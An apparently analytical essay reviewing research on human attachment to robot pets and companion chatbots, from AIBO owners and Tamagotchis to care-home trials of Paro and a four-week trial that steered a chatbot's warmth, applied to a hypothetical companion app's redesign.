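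Oi seems to hold two views. He told Suzuki that "all things have a bit of soul," but he told Satō that AIBO has no feelings and mirrors its owner's. In *The march of the robot dogs*, the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that relationships with robot dogs require "sentimentality of a morally deplorable sort". He says people have a weak duty to see the world accurately, and companies act unethically when they design robots that encourage owners to fail in that duty.

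Sparrow's objection is strongest against owners who are mistaken about what they own. Genie Boutchia, of Plymouth, Massachusetts, apparently understood what she owned. In The Christian Science Monitor's *If you kick a robotic dog, is it wrong?*, she says she felt guilty for playing less with her AIBO, Lila, than with two newer models, although she knew Lila didn't care. When a buyer offered her $850 for Lila, she decided not to sell. That is better evidence of attachment than a name or a funeral, because she kept the old robot even though she had two that were more advanced. If she wasn't deceived, it is harder to say how the feeling harms her, though Sparrow could reply, perhaps rightly, that it is sentimental to indulge a feeling one knows to be baseless.

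### What owners wrote about AIBO

Owners like Boutchia seem to have been common on AIBO discussion forums. In *Hardware companions*, Friedman, Kahn and Hagman (2003) collected 6,438 posts that people had written for one another, not for researchers. They categorized the posts by what people wrote about AIBO, and a single post could fall into several categories.

| What the posts credited to AIBO | Share |
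|---|---|
| Being a piece of technology | 75% |
| Mental states, such as feelings or intentions | 60% |
| Social rapport, such as companionship | 59% |
| Being lifelike | 49% |
| Moral standing, such as rights or deserving respect | 12% |

The figure for moral standing comes from a later summary by Kahn, Kanda and colleagues (2012), in *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now*. They describe the analysis as covering just over 3,000 posts about members' relationships with their robots, so the shares probably don't apply to all 6,438. They also switch between shares of members and shares of posts, which could differ substantially because a few devoted owners may have written a large share of the posts. The Christian Science Monitor reports a figure below 10%, but only for the belief that AIBO had rights or could be blamed, which is narrower than moral standing.

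More forum members described AIBO as having a mind or being a companion than called it lifelike, and very few thought they owed it anything. One member, whose AIBO, Spaz, looked like a metal puppy, wrote that he cared about it "as a pal", called it part of the family, and added, "he's more of a person to me." Phillips and de Visser call this emergent anthropomorphism.

The low figure for moral standing may not hold for children. In another study that Kahn and colleagues describe, 76% of children granted moral standing to AIBO and 86% to a live dog. But two of the five questions were about whether it would be all right to throw AIBO in the garbage or destroy it. As Kahn and colleagues point out, a child could also answer no to both about an expensive computer.

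### A plain body and a disobedient character

AIBO's designers had already tried a version of what Mia's safety team proposes. According to *The Robot Dog Fetches for Whom?*, they gave AIBO a distinctly mechanical look, partly to keep people's expectations low. Its lifelike movements then made a stronger impression by contrast. They also timed its responses so that it reacted to a loud noise at once but paused before responding to some other things, as though thinking. If this worked as they intended, making a product look less alive can increase the effect of its remaining lifelike behaviour. Users might likewise expect less of Mia with a plain icon, and be more impressed when it asked about the interview.

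Children also seem to have responded to AIBO's behavior. University of Washington's *Researchers studying whether a robot dog is kids best friend* (2002) describes a study of 80 preschoolers, who cuddled stuffed dogs but also tossed, squashed and sat on them. They tended to touch AIBO gently and stroke its back. A cuddly appearance can't explain the gentler treatment, because AIBO had a hard metallic shell and the stuffed dogs were soft. AIBO's responsiveness might explain it, although preschoolers may also be careful with anything that looks expensive.

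Norimatsu thinks people loved AIBO because it was disobedient. It ignored commands at first and changed over the years in response to its owner, who came to feel that they had raised it. *Free creatures*, a 2000 paper by Frédéric Kaplan, a researcher at Sony's laboratory in Paris, is about the role of uselessness in the design of artificial pets. Whether people like an unpredictable machine probably depends on how much trouble it causes them. AIBO's owners didn't need it to fetch a ball, but the bomb-disposal robot that kept driving into ditches infuriated its team because they needed it to work.

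A robot pet with no practical use also makes it possible to study attachment separately from reliance. AIBO's owners didn't ask it for advice, so whatever they felt for it can't have come from depending on its answers.

AIBO had some humanlike cues. Sony programmed it to express emotions, the last models could talk, and Mori said she enjoyed their conversations. A much simpler toy provides stronger evidence that people can become attached without such cues.

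### How a Tamagotchi creates an obligation

The toy company Bandai released the Tamagotchi in 1996 and eventually sold 40 million of them, half in Japan, according to *Haptic Creatures* (Katsuno and White, 2022). Each was a plastic egg on a key chain, with a low-resolution screen showing a creature loosely based on a chicken.

Bandai's instructions told the owner to watch two gauges, hunger and happiness, each with four hearts that started out empty. Feeding the creature filled the hunger hearts, playing with it filled the happiness hearts, and both emptied over time. The creature also made messes that the owner had to clean up, and it sometimes fell ill. The egg beeped when the creature needed something, even if the owner was at school. With prompt care the creature grew into a healthy, well-behaved adult, but if neglected it became moody or sick and eventually died. *As Robot Pets and Dolls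 Multiply, Children React in New Ways* reports that even the best-kept Tamagotchi died or sprouted wings after about two weeks, often leaving its owner gloomy and guilty.

Unlike a doll, which a child can put away, a Tamagotchi needed care on its own schedule. Donath stresses in *Artificial Pets* that it had no off switch. An owner who ignored it was therefore letting it starve, and nobody else was going to feed it. Each feeding also added to the time the owner had invested, which gave them more to lose. Donath adds that leaving dinner to play a game looks obsessive, but the same behaviour looks responsible once people think of the program as a pet that needs help.

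Donath supports the point about the off switch by noting that virtual pets on computer screens, which owners could turn off, never became nearly as popular as those without an off switch. But the on-screen pets also had no body to carry around, so the comparison can't show how much the switch mattered. Sales also measure popularity better than attachment.

This design doesn't require a human face, a voice or the word "I". The gauges do name states that people share with animals, but a stricter designer could relabel "hunger" as "energy". The pet would still beep and eventually die, and these features seem to produce most of the attachment.

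The feeling of obligation didn't necessarily last. Bandai realised too late that the craze was over, and unsold stock led to the largest loss in its history. Katsuno and White report that Japanese robot companies now talk about a "three-month barrier", after which owners tend to lose interest. Owners can feel an urgent need to tend to a product for a few weeks without finding it irreplaceable.

### Turkle's fieldwork

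Sherry Turkle (2004) described in *Computers and the Human Spirit* how children decided whether virtual pets were alive. In the early 1980s, children had argued about whether a computer could think or knew it was cheating. With Furby, a furry talking toy released in 1998, they talked about how they felt about it and how it seemed to feel about them. Katherine, aged five, said her Furby was more alive than a Tamagotchi because "it sleeps with me". Jen, aged nine, said she really liked taking care of hers, "So, I guess it is alive", but noted that it needed batteries and so wasn't an animal. Many children settled on "sort of alive".

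Jen cared first, and concluded from her caring that the machine was alive. If other users think as she did, the link between attachment and anthropomorphism that Hu and colleagues found in companion apps may exist partly because attachment leads people to see the machine as more human. Making the machine seem less human would then reduce attachment less than the correlation suggests.

Turkle's explanation is that people feel connected to an object when it invites their care and then thrives. Her interviews make this plausible but can't separate the effect of caring for Furby from the effects of its other features. Furby had a face, learned to speak and said "I love you", which is plainly relationship-seeking behaviour. Responses also varied. According to the NSF, the American government's science funding agency, when Turkle gave Furby, AIBO and a robotic baby doll to 40 older people, some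 explored them simply as gadgets, while others felt both drawn to bond with them and repelled by the idea.

One woman told Turkle that AIBO was better than a real dog because it wouldn't "die suddenly and make you feel very sad". Mori had thought much the same until her AIBO stopped moving. People who choose a machine to avoid grief may be especially unprepared when the manufacturer stops supporting it.

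### Fur, warmth and no face

Some newer companion robots have even fewer humanlike cues than AIBO. Qoobo, made by Yukai Engineering, is a furry cushion with a tail and no head. Sensors measure how hard and how fast the user strokes it, and the tail moves to match. The tail also wags by itself now and then. Casio's Moflin is a small furry robot without legs. Groove X's Lovot has a face, but its makers also focused on touch, warming its skin to the body temperature of a newborn baby.

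Katsuno introduced Qoobo to 20 people at a university workshop in June 2019, and three of them took it home for a week. He and White focus on two students, whose accounts they consider typical in theme but especially evocative. Hikari missed her family's cat. On the first evening she tossed Qoobo from side to side as she used to toss the cat, but within days she noticed that it never got warm and was "too obedient". The brush of its tail could still remind her of the cat. Kaori, whose allergies had kept her from having a furry pet, kept Qoobo for about three months. Her mother found it creepy. Kaori decided it couldn't replace a pet, mainly because it never came up to her, but she found herself reaching for it when she lost a video game.

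Kaori also compared Qoobo with Siri, Apple's voice assistant, which she had sometimes talked to when she was lonely. Siri's words had clear meanings, so a wrong answer disappointed her and reminded her that it was a program. Qoobo's tail can't give a wrong answer, so for her, at least, taking away language removed one of those reminders. Neither student said that losing Qoobo would upset her. Their accounts show comfort and some affection, but these fall well short of Mori's feelings for her AIBO. Both women wanted Qoobo to be warmer, to approach them and to be a bit defiant. A cat can do all of this, so none of it requires humanlike cues.

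For the most recent study of owners, *Emotional Engagement and Well-Being in Japanese Households Through Aibo*, Miyazawa and Yoshie (2026) interviewed five people who had each owned the new aibo for more than a year. Many felt that aibo needed them and responded to their care. They read its odd pauses and wanderings as signs of individuality, and felt a temporary loss when it went away for repairs, which they likened to a stay in hospital. Some had named it after a pet that had died. Miyazawa and Yoshie recruited participants through personal contacts and online owner communities, so these are probably among the most devoted owners, and people who had stopped using aibo after a few months would not have been included.

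Some of those owners also bought treats for their aibo. Bandai profited when it sold a Tamagotchi, but a company that charges for treats or a monthly subscription profits for as long as the owner keeps caring for the pet. That gives the company a financial incentive to make the pet seem needy, and a rule against humanlike cues wouldn't remove that incentive.

People also want to be needed. Older adults in a study by Lazar (2016) liked the support a robotic pet might offer but also wanted the give and take of looking after an animal. Removing every sign that the product needs care might make it safer for some owners, but others might no longer see a point in having it.

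Judging by these products, an animal's movements, touch and apparent needs can probably create much of the attachment that a human face and voice create in other products. Nobody in these studies had a humanlike version to begin with, so the studies don't show that users who lose one will move to a pet-like version. Toys that put a chatbot inside a stuffed animal combine both kinds of cue, so if their makers removed the human-sounding lines, the child would still have a soft animal that replies.

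### When attachment becomes dependence

Many of the owners described here were attached, but few showed signs of emotional dependence. Kaori used Qoobo to calm down after a game, much as another player might drink tea. It would be more worrying if she couldn't calm down without it, or stopped phoning her mother because she had it. Children who panicked when a Furby broke showed separation distress, but judging whether they were dependent would require knowing how they were doing a few weeks later.

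The robots did not always replace human company, either. Waki Kamino spent months in Tokyo among owners of aibo, Lovot and RoBoHoN, a small humanoid. Tech Briefs' *People, Not Design Features, Make a Robot Social* reports that the owners she met held birthday parties for their robots and had "rich friend connections", some of which they had made through the robots. She met many of them at cafés and conventions, where the loneliest owners are least likely to be. One couple had chosen a robot over a living pet because it carried less "emotional risk", yet they had arranged for someone to look after the robot when they died. They were seriously attached to it, but nothing in the account suggests that the attachment was harming them.

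A habit can also be harmful without a strong bond. A child who leaves the dinner table every night to feed a Tamagotchi may forget it within a month. While the craze lasts, it still takes time from the family because of how the toy works, not because the child loves it very much. A survey that measured only affection would wrongly identify Mori as having a problem and overlook the child.

Mia's safety team could create the same difficulty by accident if it replaced the drawn face with a potted plant that droops when the user stays away and perks up when they return. The plant has no name, voice or opinions, so the new design would pass any checklist meant to screen out humanlike cues. But unlike a plant that stayed green whether or not anyone visited, it would give a user awake at three in the morning another reason to open the app.

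## Experiments with simple robots

Experimenters have varied single features of machines, some of them inexpensive enough to destroy. Most of these experiments measured how reluctant people were to harm the machine, while trials in care homes measured whether it made residents less lonely or agitated. Nobody has tested whether a drooping plant would keep Mia's users coming back.

### A toy bug called Frank

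In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to watch a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that moves like an insect, and then hit it with a mallet. About half saw the toy moving and the others saw it lying still. Within each half, a third got no story. Another third read that the toy was called Frank, was friendly, liked the colour red and had been excited since playing with some other bugs. The rest read about "this object", which had been around the lab for a few months and had behaved oddly since it got out of the building.

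The experimenters timed how long each person waited before striking. The average was 3.5 seconds with no story, 5.4 seconds for Frank and 6.1 seconds for the object with a past. The two stories did not differ significantly, and movement made no clear difference overall. The stories had their clearest effect when the toy lay still: people waited 6.5 seconds with a story and 2.6 seconds without one. When it moved, the gap was small and could have been due to chance.

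The second story matters more to Mia's safety team because it gives the toy a history but no name, preferences or feelings. The tally of missions also gave the bomb-disposal robot Scooby-Doo a history. If a history is enough to make people hesitate, deleting Mia's name and backstory would leave much of the attachment in place, because long-standing users have their own history with the app.

People might also have paused because a toy with a story seemed more valuable, or because its odd behaviour made them curious. Darling and colleagues have some evidence that sympathy played a part. Participants who scored high on a questionnaire about compassion for others waited 6.4 seconds, and the rest waited 3.6. Among those who saw a motionless toy, more compassionate participants waited longer only if the toy had a story. One participant felt for the toy "because I am also here in the Lab". The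 overall effect of each story was only just significant, on a lenient one-tailed test, but the result for the motionless toy remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

The toys were identical, and the story was on a sheet of paper. So part of what shapes people's reactions lies outside the product, and redesigning the interface can't change it. For Mia, the equivalents of that story are its app-store description, its advertisements and friends' recommendations. A company that replaces the face with an icon but still advertises "someone who's always there" is still giving users a story like Frank's.

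### A robot that follows a flashlight

In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) varied how well a robot responded while keeping its looks the same. The small crawling robot had two light sensors. It followed a flashlight when both were at full sensitivity, but wandered at random when one was turned down to the minimum. Twenty-five design students in Eindhoven each played with one version for three minutes. Each student then learned from a laptop that the robot had not evolved enough intelligence, and the experimenter handed them a hammer and told them to kill the robot before it could pass on its genes.

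Students hit the wandering robot 9.6 times on average and the responsive one 3.4 times. The lower count could reflect harder blows rather than mercy, because the experimenter repeated the order until the robot stopped moving and its lights went out. The two versions ended up about equally damaged. Bartneck and colleagues had planned to measure hesitation too, but the camera recorded no sound. They also acknowledge that students may have taken the responsive robot for a more expensive one.

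The students' remarks are easier to interpret. One called the robot innocent, another said "I didn't like to kill the poor boy", and almost all of them giggled or laughed while hammering. The robot had no face or voice, so a machine evidently needs neither to make people uneasy about destroying it. The experiment is weak evidence that people are more uneasy when the robot follows a light, because the groups had only 11 and 14 students.

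### A cat that asks to stay on

In a follow-up, *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*, Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) replaced the hammer with a dial. Their robot, the iCat, spoke and had a cat's face with moving eyebrows and lips. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with the iCat, which suggested colours. Its suggestions were either good or bad, and it was either polite, asking whether it might make a suggestion, or pushy, insisting that it was its turn.

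The experimenter then told the participant by walkie-talkie to switch the robot off. The iCat pleaded to stay on, and its speech slowed down as the dial turned. All 38 people in the analysis switched it off in the end, after these average delays:

| | Polite | Pushy |
|---|---|---|
| Good suggestions | 34.5 seconds | 15.3 seconds |
| Bad suggestions | 17.7 seconds | 11.8 seconds |

This is some of the better evidence for Mia's redesign. The face and voice stayed the same, and a change of manner cut the average delay roughly in half. Bad suggestions cut it by almost as much, but making Mia less useful isn't a realistic option. Each group had only 8 or 11 people, and the delays varied widely within groups, so both effect sizes are very uncertain.

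Some of the delay came from people talking to the robot. Bartneck told KAZU (2013) that people argued with the robot and apologised, explaining that they really had to do it now. Anyone who stopped to answer the robot took longer, whether or not they felt sorry for it.

Every participant had also read that switching off the robot would permanently erase its memory and personality. Like Frank's story, that warning was on paper. It may have caused much of the hesitation, since people might also hesitate to permanently erase a useful spreadsheet. Because everyone read the same warning and heard the same pleading, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

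### A dinosaur on video

Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2013), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, showed people two videos of Pleo, a toy robot dinosaur. In one, someone treated it kindly, and in the other, someone tortured it. The torture video raised viewers' physiological arousal and left them with more negative feelings and fewer positive ones. Viewers also expressed concern for the robot.

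Some of the viewers had played with a Pleo for ten minutes beforehand and the others had never seen one, but this made no detectable difference to their distress. If the distress had come from a bond with the robot, those who had played with one should have been more upset, although ten minutes is very little time to form a bond. More likely, viewers were reacting to the scene, much as Heider and Simmel's audience saw fear in a triangle. Some may have disliked watching anyone behave so violently, whatever the target.

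A robot's appearance can affect how much people pity it. In an experiment by Riek and colleagues, which Darling and colleagues describe, people watched videos of humans mistreating robots that ranged from mechanical to humanoid. They said they felt sorrier for the humanoid robots and would rather save those in an earthquake. Removing Mia's face may therefore make people pity it less. We can't tell from these experiments whether they would also miss it less, because none of the participants had a machine of their own.

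### AIBO in nursing homes

Nursing home residents have spent more time with robots, though still not much. *Animal-assisted therapy and loneliness in nursing homes* (Banks, Willoughby and Banks, 2008) compared visits from a living dog, visits from Sony's robot dog AIBO, and no visits. The trial had 38 residents in three homes, according to Medical Xpress' *Faux Fido eases loneliness in nursing home residents* (2008). Once a week, Marian Banks took the dog or AIBO to a resident's room for half an hour. After seven weeks, both visited groups were less lonely than the group without visits.

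The dog and the robot did not differ significantly in how much they reduced loneliness, but with about a dozen people in each group, the trial could easily have missed a real difference. The comparison with no visits is also weak because those residents had neither a pet nor a visitor, and even a visitor who says little is company. Banks and Banks (2005) had earlier found that visits from living dogs helped more when residents saw the dog individually than in a group. That suggests the benefit didn't come from chatting with other residents, but it could still have come from the dog's handler.

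The residents also filled in a pet attachment questionnaire adapted for the trial, and their scores were high for both AIBO and Sparky. AIBO scored lower than Sparky on questions about animal rights and welfare, but not on general attachment or on how much the pet substituted for people. The lower score on rights is similar to what AIBO's owners wrote on their forums, where few thought they owed the robot anything.

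Residents who were more attached did not show larger falls in loneliness, and Banks and colleagues conclude that attachment was not what made the visits work. That conclusion is stronger than the data allow. Only about 25 residents had visits, and in a group that size a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so attachment could have played a moderate part without producing a significant correlation. If Banks and colleagues are right, it would be good news for Mia's safety team, because a company could weaken its users' attachment without taking away the relief from loneliness.

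### Paro switched on and switched off

Paro is a furry robot modelled on a baby harp seal, and it weighs about as much as a newborn baby. It moves its flippers and tail, opens and closes its eyes, makes seal noises and responds to the person holding it. *Effectiveness of Companion Robot Care for Dementia* summarises a New Zealand trial in which residents touched and talked to Paro more than they did the resident dog.

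*Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool* (Moyle, Jones and colleagues, 2017) reports a much larger trial, with 415 people with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. The researchers randomly assigned each home to Paro, the same seal with its robotic features disabled, or usual care. In the first two groups, a research assistant gave each resident the seal for 15 minutes, three times a week for ten weeks, and left the room or stood back so the resident could do as they liked with it. Other staff coded videos of the sessions without knowing about the other groups.

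The table gives the results over the ten weeks as effect sizes in standard deviations. On the trial's own scale, 0.2 is small and 0.6 is medium.

| Outcome | Paro against the switched-off seal | Paro against usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | More (0.61) | Not applicable |
| Engaging with it in words | More (0.29) | Not applicable |
| Pleasure | No significant difference | More (0.20) |
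| Agitation on video | No significant difference | Less (0.12) |
| Agitation as rated by care staff | No significant difference | No significant difference |

The switched-off seal is almost the reverse of Mia's redesign. It still had its eyes, fur and weight, but it no longer responded. Residents looked at it much less than at the working seal, so responsiveness clearly helped to hold their attention. Responsiveness had less effect on their mood. In the first week the working seal gave residents considerably more pleasure than the switched-off one, but by week five the gap had shrunk by more than two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant. Moyle and colleagues attribute the early results partly to novelty. The ten-week estimate for pleasure still favours the working seal, so the trial doesn't show that the two were equally good.

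A smaller pilot study had a similar result. *How do “robopets” impact the health and well‐being of residents* (Abbott, Orr and colleagues, 2019) describes the study, which compared a robotic cat with a plush toy and found no significant effect on agitation. Abbott and colleagues also combined two trials of Paro against usual care and found a modest reduction in agitation, but four trials together showed no effect on depression. Residents probably get some of the benefit of a robot pet from having something soft to hold.

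These trials kept the animal's body but removed its behaviour. Mia's team needs a comparison between Paro and a machine that responds in the same way but has a plain shell, and that comparison is missing. The headless cushion Qoobo is similar to such a machine, but its users had no Paro to compare it with.

### Newer trials and pooled results

*Wired for companionship* (Mehrabi and Ghezelbash, 2025), a recent review that covers more kinds of robot, combined 19 studies with 1,083 older adults and found that robots reduced loneliness by 0.59 standard deviations. Residents of institutions benefited more than people living at home. The effects of humanoid robots and voice assistants did not differ significantly from those of robot pets. Mehrabi and Ghezelbash take this as a sign that how users perceive the robot matters more than how sophisticated it is.

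Their numbers don't support a strong conclusion. The estimate for humanoid robots is consistent with anything from working 0.4 standard deviations better than pets to more than one standard deviation worse, and the range for voice assistants is even wider. The studies differed in their participants, countries and visit lengths. Small studies with disappointing results also seem to be missing from the literature, which would make the overall benefit look larger than it is.

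Another meta-analysis, *Digital bridges to social connection*, did find a difference between kinds of robot. Robotic pets reduced loneliness, while conversational robots had almost no effect. If machines were good company because they talk, we would expect the opposite. But each result rests on two trials, and one of the conversational robot trials involved younger people with mental health problems, so the difference could be due to the participants.

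Recent individual studies are just as mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot became less lonely and less depressed than those without one. With another robot, Hyodol, the changes were not significant. *Interventions against loneliness and social isolation in older adults* mentions a parrot robot that hatches from an egg and grows up. Its users ended up less lonely than a control group, but testing whether raising it helped would require a comparison with a parrot that arrives fully grown.

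*A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, the newest trial of Paro, assigned six group homes to one or three sessions a week for a month. Among the 85 residents, three sessions reduced the burden on caregivers more than one did, while the improvement in residents' symptoms fell just short of statistical significance. A product can evidently be valuable for its effect on the people around the user, which a measure of the user's attachment would miss.

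### Reluctance, comfort and dependence

A participant who waits six seconds before hitting Frank isn't attached to it, because they met it only a few minutes earlier. Darling's participants each received a Hexbug for taking part, but the experimenters didn't check whether anyone would have preferred Frank to a new Hexbug.

Measuring hesitation can also miss attachment. An AIBO owner might turn the robot off every night without hesitating because it will be back in the morning. In the iCat experiment, switching the robot off was permanent, which is closer to losing a companion, but the participants had known it for only eight minutes.

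The care-home trials come closer to measuring attachment, and Banks and colleagues measured it directly. But they did so while the visits were still going on, and a high score on a questionnaire about a pleasant visitor doesn't show that anyone suffered when the visits stopped. There was a hint of such distress in the Paro trial. Anger rose slightly in the early weeks, and when the researchers reviewed the videos, they found that a small group of residents accounted for it. Some were angry because the seal had interrupted them or because other residents kept handling it, and some because the assistant took it away. Five weeks after the sessions ended, both the benefits and the anger had mostly faded.

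The trials also gave residents little chance to become dependent. Residents had at most 45 minutes a week with Paro and 30 with AIBO, and someone else decided when each visit ended. Many had little company for a robot to replace, since at the start of the Paro trial they mostly sat, slept or walked about aimlessly. Mia's users can open the app whenever they like, and many have friends they could end up seeing less. To find out whether a product like Mia makes people dependent, researchers would have to let people use it freely for weeks and record any changes in the rest of their social lives.

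## A four-week trial of warmer and colder chatbots

In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks, and randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was. Participants couldn't open it whenever they liked, as Mia's users can, but they had far longer to become attached than anyone who met Frank or the iCat. Those with warmer chatbots became more attached. But those with colder ones also grew sadder about their conversations ending, and people did not become most attached to the warmest chatbot.

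The researchers came from the University of Oxford and the AI Security Institute, a UK government body. The institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026) reports that its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants.

### How a steering vector works

A language model processes text in a series of layers. At each layer it has a list of numbers, called activations, for every word or part of a word, and the next layer computes new numbers from them. A steering vector is another list of the same length. Adding it to the activations at one layer changes what the later layers compute, and so changes the reply.

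Suppose a layer had only three numbers for a word, (2.0, −1.0, 0.5), and the steering vector for warmth was (0.4, 0.2, −0.6). Adding the whole vector gives (2.4, −0.8, −0.1), adding half of it gives (2.2, −0.9, 0.2), and subtracting it gives (1.6, −1.2, 1.1). In general, the new activations are the old ones plus λ times the vector. The researchers choose λ, so they can control how warm or cold the chatbot is.

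To find the vector, Kirk and colleagues had three language models write thousands of test conversations, each with a relationship-seeking reply and a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector until adding it made relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made relationship-avoiding replies more likely. They applied it at layer 31 of Meta's downloadable Llama-3.1-70B model. The method depends on the model representing a general trait like warmth in a fairly consistent way. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) provides similar evidence for emotions, reporting internal representations of emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

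Instructing the chatbot to be warm or cold would have been simpler, but users can talk a chatbot out of its instructions. When simulated users asked for a less friendly manner, models following written instructions lost 3.9 to 4.5 points of warmth on a ten-point scale. The steered model's warmth changed by less than 0.25 points, whether users asked for more warmth or less. If Mia's safety team makes Mia colder only by rewriting its instructions, a user may be able to restore its earlier manner by asking.

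### From −1 to +1

The trial used five settings, from −1 (cold and formal) to +1 (warm and relationship-seeking). At 0, the vector had no effect on Llama's replies. Kirk and colleagues' definition of relationship-seeking included both bond-building behaviour and humanlike cues such as humour, simulated emotion and claims of personal experience.

These invented replies to someone who has argued with their sister give an idea of the range:

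| Setting | Invented reply |
|---|---|
| −1 | "Conflict between siblings is common. Options include an apology, mediation or a period without contact." |
| −0.5 | "Arguments like this are common. You could apologise, or wait a few days before contacting her." |
| 0 | "I'm sorry to hear that. It may help to wait a day and then call her. What was it about?" |
| +0.5 | "Ugh, fights with a sister are the worst. I'm glad you told me. What happened?" |
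| +1 | "My heart aches for you! I once fell out with someone I love and cried for days. I'm always here." |

In a preliminary study, 297 people rated conversations at different settings. Their ratings of warmth rose steadily with the setting, while their ratings of coherence stayed about the same across the range later used in the trial. Kirk and colleagues also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 on the same scale. The typical 2025 model was already somewhat warm, at about +0.27, and models had been getting warmer by about a tenth of a point each year.

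### Who talked about what

The trial began with 2,028 adults, recruited online to match the UK census on age, gender and race. Each person was randomly assigned a chatbot setting, a conversation topic, and a version with or without memory of earlier conversations. There were twenty combinations, with about a hundred people in each.

Half of the participants chose from 25 emotional and personal topics, such as health, careers and relationships. The others debated UK policy with a chatbot instructed to argue for each proposal. Chatbots with memory received summaries of all earlier conversations, while those without it started afresh every day.

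Conversations lasted five to ten minutes. Participants rated the chatbot after each one, and every Friday they answered questions about attachment on scales from 0 to 100. For separation distress, they rated one statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." Reliance combined two statements, one about wishing to discuss problems with the AI between sessions and one about having used its information or advice. Perceived understanding covered feeling connected, feeling understood, and believing that the AI knew what the participant was thinking or feeling.

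In all, 1,820 people completed the trial, and dropout did not differ noticeably between groups. In a separate study, 1,506 people from the same pool had a single session with the chatbot, and 1,303 of them answered follow-up questions about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to one study or the other, so comparisons between the studies are weaker than comparisons within either.

### Warmth and topic

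The table compares the two warm settings with the two cold ones, and emotional topics with political ones. The figures are points out of 100, averaged over the trial for questions that participants answered more than once.

| Outcome | Warmer against colder | Emotional against political |
|---|---|---|
| Separation distress | +6.0 | +1.9 (not significant) |
| Perceived understanding | +10.3 | +3.5 |
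| Reliance | +2.7 | +8.6 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Seeing the AI as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 | +5.7 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 | +7.4 |
| Helpfulness | +0.2 (not significant) | −4.3 |

The first column is good evidence that a colder chatbot produces less attachment. The trial randomly assigned participants to chatbots built on the same underlying model, and the groups were large enough for the differences to be reliable. The reduction is modest, however. Average separation distress was in the 40s, just on the disagreeing side of the scale, so it was roughly an eighth lower with a cold chatbot than with a warm one. A company that made its default model colder would reduce warmth by less than the difference between the warm and cold chatbots in the table.

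Users of the colder chatbots relied on them slightly less. This is some evidence against the concern, raised in the theory section, that making a chatbot less humanlike might reduce users' attachment but make them readier to follow its advice.

The topic of conversation affected reliance about three times as much as warmth did, and its effect grew from 7.2 points in the first week to 10.1 in the fourth. Part of this may come from the questions, since someone who asked about a fight with their sister can act on the advice that evening, while a debate about NHS reform leaves less to act on. The chatbots also behaved differently, with one group's discussing the user's problems and the other's arguing a case. Even so, Mia's safety team can't expect a new icon and a plainer greeting to reduce reliance much if users still bring Mia their problems every night.

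Memory made little difference to most outcomes. People with a chatbot that remembered them saw it as slightly more of a friend (3 points), but memory had no effect on how much they liked it. Most of them noticed the memory, with 83.6% saying their chatbot remembered, compared with 33.0% of those whose chatbot did not. The theory that attachment grows from shared history predicts a larger effect. A month of short conversations may be too little history to matter, and no chatbot in the trial had its memory taken away. People also thought warm chatbots remembered more than cold ones even when neither remembered anything, which might have hidden some of the effect.

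### The dose-response curve

In the trial's dose-response curve, which shows how attachment changed with the chatbot's warmth, attachment rose to a peak near +0.5 and was lower at +1. Making a chatbot less warm would therefore not always reduce attachment. Liking, seeing the AI as a friend, and the intention to seek AI companionship followed a similar pattern.

Toning down a very warm product could therefore make its users more attached. Suppose average separation distress was 41 at both cold settings, 45 at 0, 49 at +0.5 and 45 at +1. These scores are invented, but they reproduce the trial's 6-point gap between the warm and cold settings. If Mia started at +1, a redesign to +0.5 would raise distress by 4 points, and a second redesign to 0 would only bring it back to 45. To reduce distress below that, the team would have to make Mia colder than an ordinary chatbot. A checklist of humanlike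 cues would show an improvement at every step.

Whether a redesign reduces attachment therefore depends on how warm the product is to begin with. A typical 2025 chatbot, at +0.27, was already below the peak, so making it colder should reduce attachment. A companion that claims to have wept over a lost love may be above the peak. Mia's team could estimate where its product falls by having another language model score the old and new versions against a written rubric, as Kirk and colleagues did with their 100 models.

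Kirk and colleagues compare the drop at +1 to the uncanny valley, the idea that robots become unsettling when they look almost but not quite human. A chatbot's claim to have cried for days may likewise remind people that it can't cry. That explanation is plausible, but the trial didn't test it.

The peak may also be in a different place for Mia's users. The trial's participants came from the general public, whereas people who pay for a companion have already chosen something warm and may like more warmth than most people do. The trial tested only five settings, so the researchers can't locate the peak precisely. Each participant also had the same setting throughout, so nobody saw a chatbot go from +1 to +0.5.

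### Liking and wanting

Addiction researchers distinguish liking, the pleasure something gives, from wanting, the drive to get more of it. The two usually go together, but in addiction people may keep wanting a drug they enjoy less and less. Kirk and colleagues think relationship-seeking chatbots can produce a mild version of this pattern.

Liking changed much as the researchers predicted. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm chatbots 11 points more engaging than the cold ones. Ratings then fell by 0.17 points per session for the warm chatbots and rose by 0.19 for the cold ones, so the gap was only 4 points by the twentieth session. Novelty wearing off can't fully explain this, because it should have lowered both ratings.

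This is encouraging for a company considering a colder product, since early complaints will probably overstate how much new users will mind it later. For the same reason, companies that train a chatbot on people's reactions to single conversations will overestimate how much users will enjoy its warmth a month later. But these participants were paid to come back every day. Some of Mia's users would leave in the first week, before they got used to a colder chatbot.

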